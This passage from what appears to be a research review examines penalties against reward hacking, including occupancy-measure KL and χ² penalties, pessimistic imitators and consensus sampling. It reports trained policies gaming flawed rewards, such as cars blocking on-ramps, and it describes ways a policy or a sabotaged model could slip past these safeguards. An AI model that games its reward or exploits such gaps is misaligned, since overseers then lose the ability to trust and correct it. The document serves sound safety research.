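Here each gain is an improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of that reward, and χ² compares the two occupancy measures. With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, a measured gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. But if the policy spends all its time in a context where the reference policy spends one ten-thousandth of its time, χ² is at least 9,999. The measured gain must then exceed 60 standard deviations for the formula to guarantee any true gain.

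A designer can't know r without knowing the true reward, and so can't set the penalty from this formula alone. The formula also doesn't guarantee that improvement is possible. For every r between 0 and 1, the paper constructs an environment in which a better policy exists but the right-hand side is never positive.

No penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee of this kind. Suppose a reference policy starts in a good state and has a 1 percent chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad state. A policy that doubles this chance adds only about 0.004 nats of KL divergence per step. But with a discount factor of 0.99, its share of time in the good state falls from 50 to 34 percent. If the flawed reward favors the bad state, the measured score rises while the true reward falls.

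### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments with flawed rewards:

- Self-driving cars earned reward for average traffic speed, and without a penalty they learned to block on-ramps so that the highway would flow freely.
- A pandemic simulator left out the political cost of restrictions.
- The diabetes simulator overweighted the price of insulin.
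- A robot in a small grid could stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered.
- A language model optimized a small reward model, and a larger one provided the "true" reward.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. The occupancy measures are over both states and actions.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
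|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action |

The occupancy penalties clearly did better in the glucose simulator, where penalizing actions gave no improvement over the reference policy. In traffic, most of the benefit came from having any penalty at all. In the pandemic simulator, even the χ² occupancy penalty closed only about 11 percent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. For the language model, χ² did slightly better than KL and varied less between runs (a standard deviation of 0.07 versus 0.27).

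These results are best cases, because the researchers chose each coefficient using the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward would have little need for the penalty. The researchers also found that the χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients, which matters more in practice.

### When no penalty weight works

An occupancy penalty can separate improvements from hacks only if hacks diverge more from the reference policy per unit of reward gained. Suppose the reference policy earns a reward of 2, a good policy earns 5 with a divergence of 2, and a hacking policy earns 8 with a divergence of 3. The good policy beats the reference policy only if the penalty weight is below 1.5, but it beats the hacking policy only if the weight is above 3, so no weight works. If the hacking policy had a divergence of 5, any weight between 1 and 1.5 would work.

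In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) looked for such a weight in four small gridworlds. In each of ten runs, they trained a safe reference policy, a policy that exploited the flawed reward, and a policy that maximized the true reward. They then calculated whether any weight would rank the third policy above the other two.

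Often no weight was suitable. For policies that chose among actions smoothly according to estimated value, a suitable weight existed in all ten runs of one gridworld and in no run of the other three. For policies that nearly always took the action with the highest estimated value, a suitable weight existed in 0 to 60 percent of runs, depending on the gridworld and the divergence. In a gridworld where a switch makes worthless rocks look valuable, no weight worked in any run.

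This test is strict because it compares only three fixed policies, and an optimizer might find a fourth that makes a smaller improvement without hacking. Opryshko and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, which discards new experience if training on it would produce a policy that scores lower under the agent's current estimates. One of their gridworlds is a tomato-watering task much like the one where the χ² occupancy penalty did well, but they used a different reference policy, so the choice of reference policy probably matters as much as the choice of divergence. Still, their result shows that careful tuning can't always make a penalty work, because sometimes no suitable weight exists.

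### Why text is different

Occupancy measures help less with language models. When a model writes one token at a time, the state is the whole text so far, so each state occurs at most once in an episode and can be reached by only one sequence of tokens. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in this case the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the ordinary KL divergence summed over tokens, apart from discounting.

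If a policy makes a one-in-10,000 opening certain, the opening adds 9.2 nats to the penalty overall, the same as before, however long the odd context lasts. Every later text with that opening is 10,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, so the 9.2 nats recur at every later step. But each step is weighted by its small share of the total time, and these shares add up to 1.

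The one remaining difference is that the objective weighs this total against the average reward per step instead of the total reward, which is like raising the KL coefficient in proportion to the length of the episode. This keeps the penalty for switching context from counting for less in long episodes, but a developer can do the same without an occupancy measure.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. With KL divergence, whether they differ depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes the complete history, the same equality holds, because tool outputs and user replies don't contribute to the divergence. The occupancy penalty differs only if the state omits part of the history, so that different texts can count as the same state.

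A commenter in the forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that a conversation has to look normal both token by token and in a high-level summary. The commenter expected strange texts with low divergence to have strange summaries, but wasn't sure that the reference model would give those summaries a low probability.

Such a penalty is limited because the KL divergence between two distributions of summaries can never exceed the divergence between the full texts. Someone who reads only a summary can't learn more about who wrote the text than someone who reads all of it. If the silent teacher diverges from Mixtral by 10 nats, a summary such as "the teacher said nothing" adds at most 10 nats.

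Summaries could still make a penalty more selective. A model that learns to solve equations may change the wording of its reasoning a lot while the summary barely changes, so a designer could allow a large divergence for tokens and a very small one for summaries. With a limit of 1 nat on summaries, a type of conversation that the reference model produces once in 10,000 times could occur at most 16 percent of the time, even if ordinary learning raised the divergence for tokens to 100 nats. But someone would have to choose what the summaries record, and a policy could still behave strangely in ways they don't record. Estimating how often the reference model produces a rare summary would also take very many samples.

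### A pessimistic reference model

Cohen and colleagues prefer to keep the KL penalty and replace the reference model. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses about the demonstrator, so an action can get some probability even if only one hypothesis supports it. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and uses the leftover probability as its chance of asking a person for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed this imitator in earlier work.

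The imitator ranks hypotheses by their current weight and treats those in a top set as plausible. A hypothesis belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer chooses.

Suppose three hypotheses predict how an employee will respond to an unusual question. Hypothesis A has weight 0.90, B has 0.09 and C has 0.01. If α is 0.005, all three are in the top set. If α is 0.05, C drops out because 0.01 is less than 0.05 times the total weight of 1.

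| Action | A | B | C | Ordinary mixture | Pessimistic, α = 0.005 | Pessimistic, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.8735 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Refer to a supervisor | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.1175 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 0.90 | 0.20 |

If A is true, the employee never stays silent. Under the ordinary mixture, a policy can still choose silence with a divergence of 4.7 nats. Each further step of silence adds only about 0.1 nats, because C has become the only hypothesis that fits. Under either pessimistic imitator, silence has probability zero, so any policy that stays silent has infinite divergence.

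### Why the pessimistic limit is at least as strict

Write μ for the true demonstrator and ν for the pessimistic imitator. If μ is in the top set, then ν takes a minimum over a set that includes μ, so for every action

ν(action) ≤ μ(action)

Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

ln [ policy(action) / ν(action) ] ≥ ln [ policy(action) / μ(action) ]

Averaging over what the policy does, and adding up the steps, gives

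KL(policy ‖ ν) ≥ KL(policy ‖ μ)

A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator. This guarantee does not hold for an ordinary imitator. The proof also covers the twin hypotheses of Theorem 1. Adding a twin to the top set can only lower the minimum, so it can't reduce the KL penalty for non-human behavior.

The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be among the imitator's hypotheses. If α is also less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, that hypothesis stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if its prior weight is 0.001 and the designer accepts a 1 percent chance of failure, α must be below 0.00001. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses in the top set, which usually means more requests for help.

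This result assumes that the demonstrator produced the history, but the formula for the weights counts every earlier action as evidence, and a trained policy can exploit that. In the earlier example with actions a and b, if the normal mode is true and α is 0.05, the first three b's add 4.6 nats each to the KL penalty. By then the normal mode's weight has fallen to about 0.01, so it drops out of the top set, and the pessimistic imitator gives the next b a probability of 0.99. The context switch is therefore still possible, though entering it adds 13.8 nats to the penalty instead of 9.2. Making α a hundred times smaller requires only one more b at 4.6 nats.

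The natural fix is to update the weights only on actions the demonstrator took, including the answers to requests for help. Each b would then add 4.6 nats, no matter how many came before it. This is a limited form of treating the policy's actions as interventions, and it seems essential if a pessimistic imitator is used as a reference for a trained policy.

### How often it asks for help

The pessimistic imitator's probabilities can sum to less than 1, so there may be no policy close to it that always acts. In the example with α at 0.05, they sum to 0.8, so a policy that never asked for help would add at least 0.22 nats of KL divergence at that step, and at least 223 nats over 1,000 similar steps. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the policy decline to act, and recommend that it ask a person whenever it declines.

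The imitator asks for help with probability pₜ at step t, and the sum of pₜ³ over all time is finite, so pₜ tends to zero. The number of requests can still be large. For example, a probability of 1/√t satisfies the condition and falls to one in 1,000 by the millionth step, but it produces about 2,000 requests by then.

Many of those requests would probably come in new situations. When an unprecedented event occurs, any twins in the top set start to disagree with the true hypothesis, so the minimum is low for nearly every action. An ordinary imitator then gives the policy an opportunity, whereas a pessimistic one defers to a person. That is the right response, but an agent that works through the night may often have to wait for someone to be available.

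The guarantee also covers only the difference between the imitator and the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator is a randomly chosen member of a staff of 10,000, and one of them sabotages every task. A policy that always imitates the saboteur has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the true demonstrator, so a limit of 10 nats allows it. The designers need demonstrators who never sabotage tasks, or who do it so rarely that no policy within the limit could make it common.

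Nobody knows how to build a pessimistic imitator of useful size. The definition requires comparing all the plausible hypotheses, and Cohen and colleagues say that how to approximate this efficiently is an open question. An ensemble of separately trained networks is the obvious candidate, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. If five networks each give another empty reply a probability of 0.98, the minimum is also 0.98. For these reasons, Cohen and colleagues have no experiments on this proposal. They also accept that it could limit how far an agent surpasses people.

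### Sampling where models agree

Consensus sampling applies a similar idea to complete responses and works with existing models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that a designer has k models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws a response from it and has all k models calculate that response's probability. It accepts the response with probability

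(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

Otherwise it tries again, up to R times, and then abstains.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If a response has probabilities of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 under the three models, the algorithm accepts it 90 percent of the time. If one model has been sabotaged and gives some harmful code a probability of 0.3, while the other two give it one in a million, the algorithm accepts the code about one time in 100,000.

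The probability of an unsafe response is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This bound holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", so the designer doesn't need to recognize unsafe responses. The bound can therefore protect against dangers that inspection can't find, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image.

In a small test, Kalai and colleagues combined two ordinary image sources with one that hid a credit card number in each image. Across 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained 37 percent of the time when allowed one attempt and never when allowed four. But the test was easy, because the sabotaged source gave zero probability to every image except its own.

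Long text is much harder for the algorithm, because safe models may rarely give similar probabilities to the same full response. If two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9^R. Bringing this limit below 10 percent takes 22 attempts, which also multiplies the limit on risk by 22. The overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the response, in which case the algorithm would almost always abstain.

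A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to avoid this by returning one of the rejected responses when every attempt fails. It reports better safety and usefulness in its experiments. But its limit on risk includes an extra term for these fallback responses, and that term is negligible only if the models overlap enough for failure to be rare. If the overlap is one in a million and there are 20 attempts, more than 99.99 percent of responses are fallbacks, and the limit guarantees almost nothing about their risk.

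Consensus sampling also isn't yet a reference model for a KL penalty. A per-token KL penalty needs the reference model's next-token probabilities after any text the policy might write. Consensus sampling scores complete responses, so computing its next-token probabilities would require summing the probabilities of every possible continuation.

One could instead penalize whole responses, using the average of the s lowest probabilities as the reference. This average is never higher than the average over the s safe models, so by the same argument as for the pessimistic imitator, a KL budget against it would be at least as strict as one against those models. However, the policy could still amplify anything the safe models do rarely. A one-in-a-million chance of a bad response is acceptable when the system only samples responses, but a policy trained on reward can make that response certain with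 a divergence of about 14 nats.

The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, and Kalai and colleagues leave repeated interactions and agents to future work. If a conversation already contains 20 empty replies, every safe model may predict another one. The models would then agree closely, and the algorithm would accept the empty reply.
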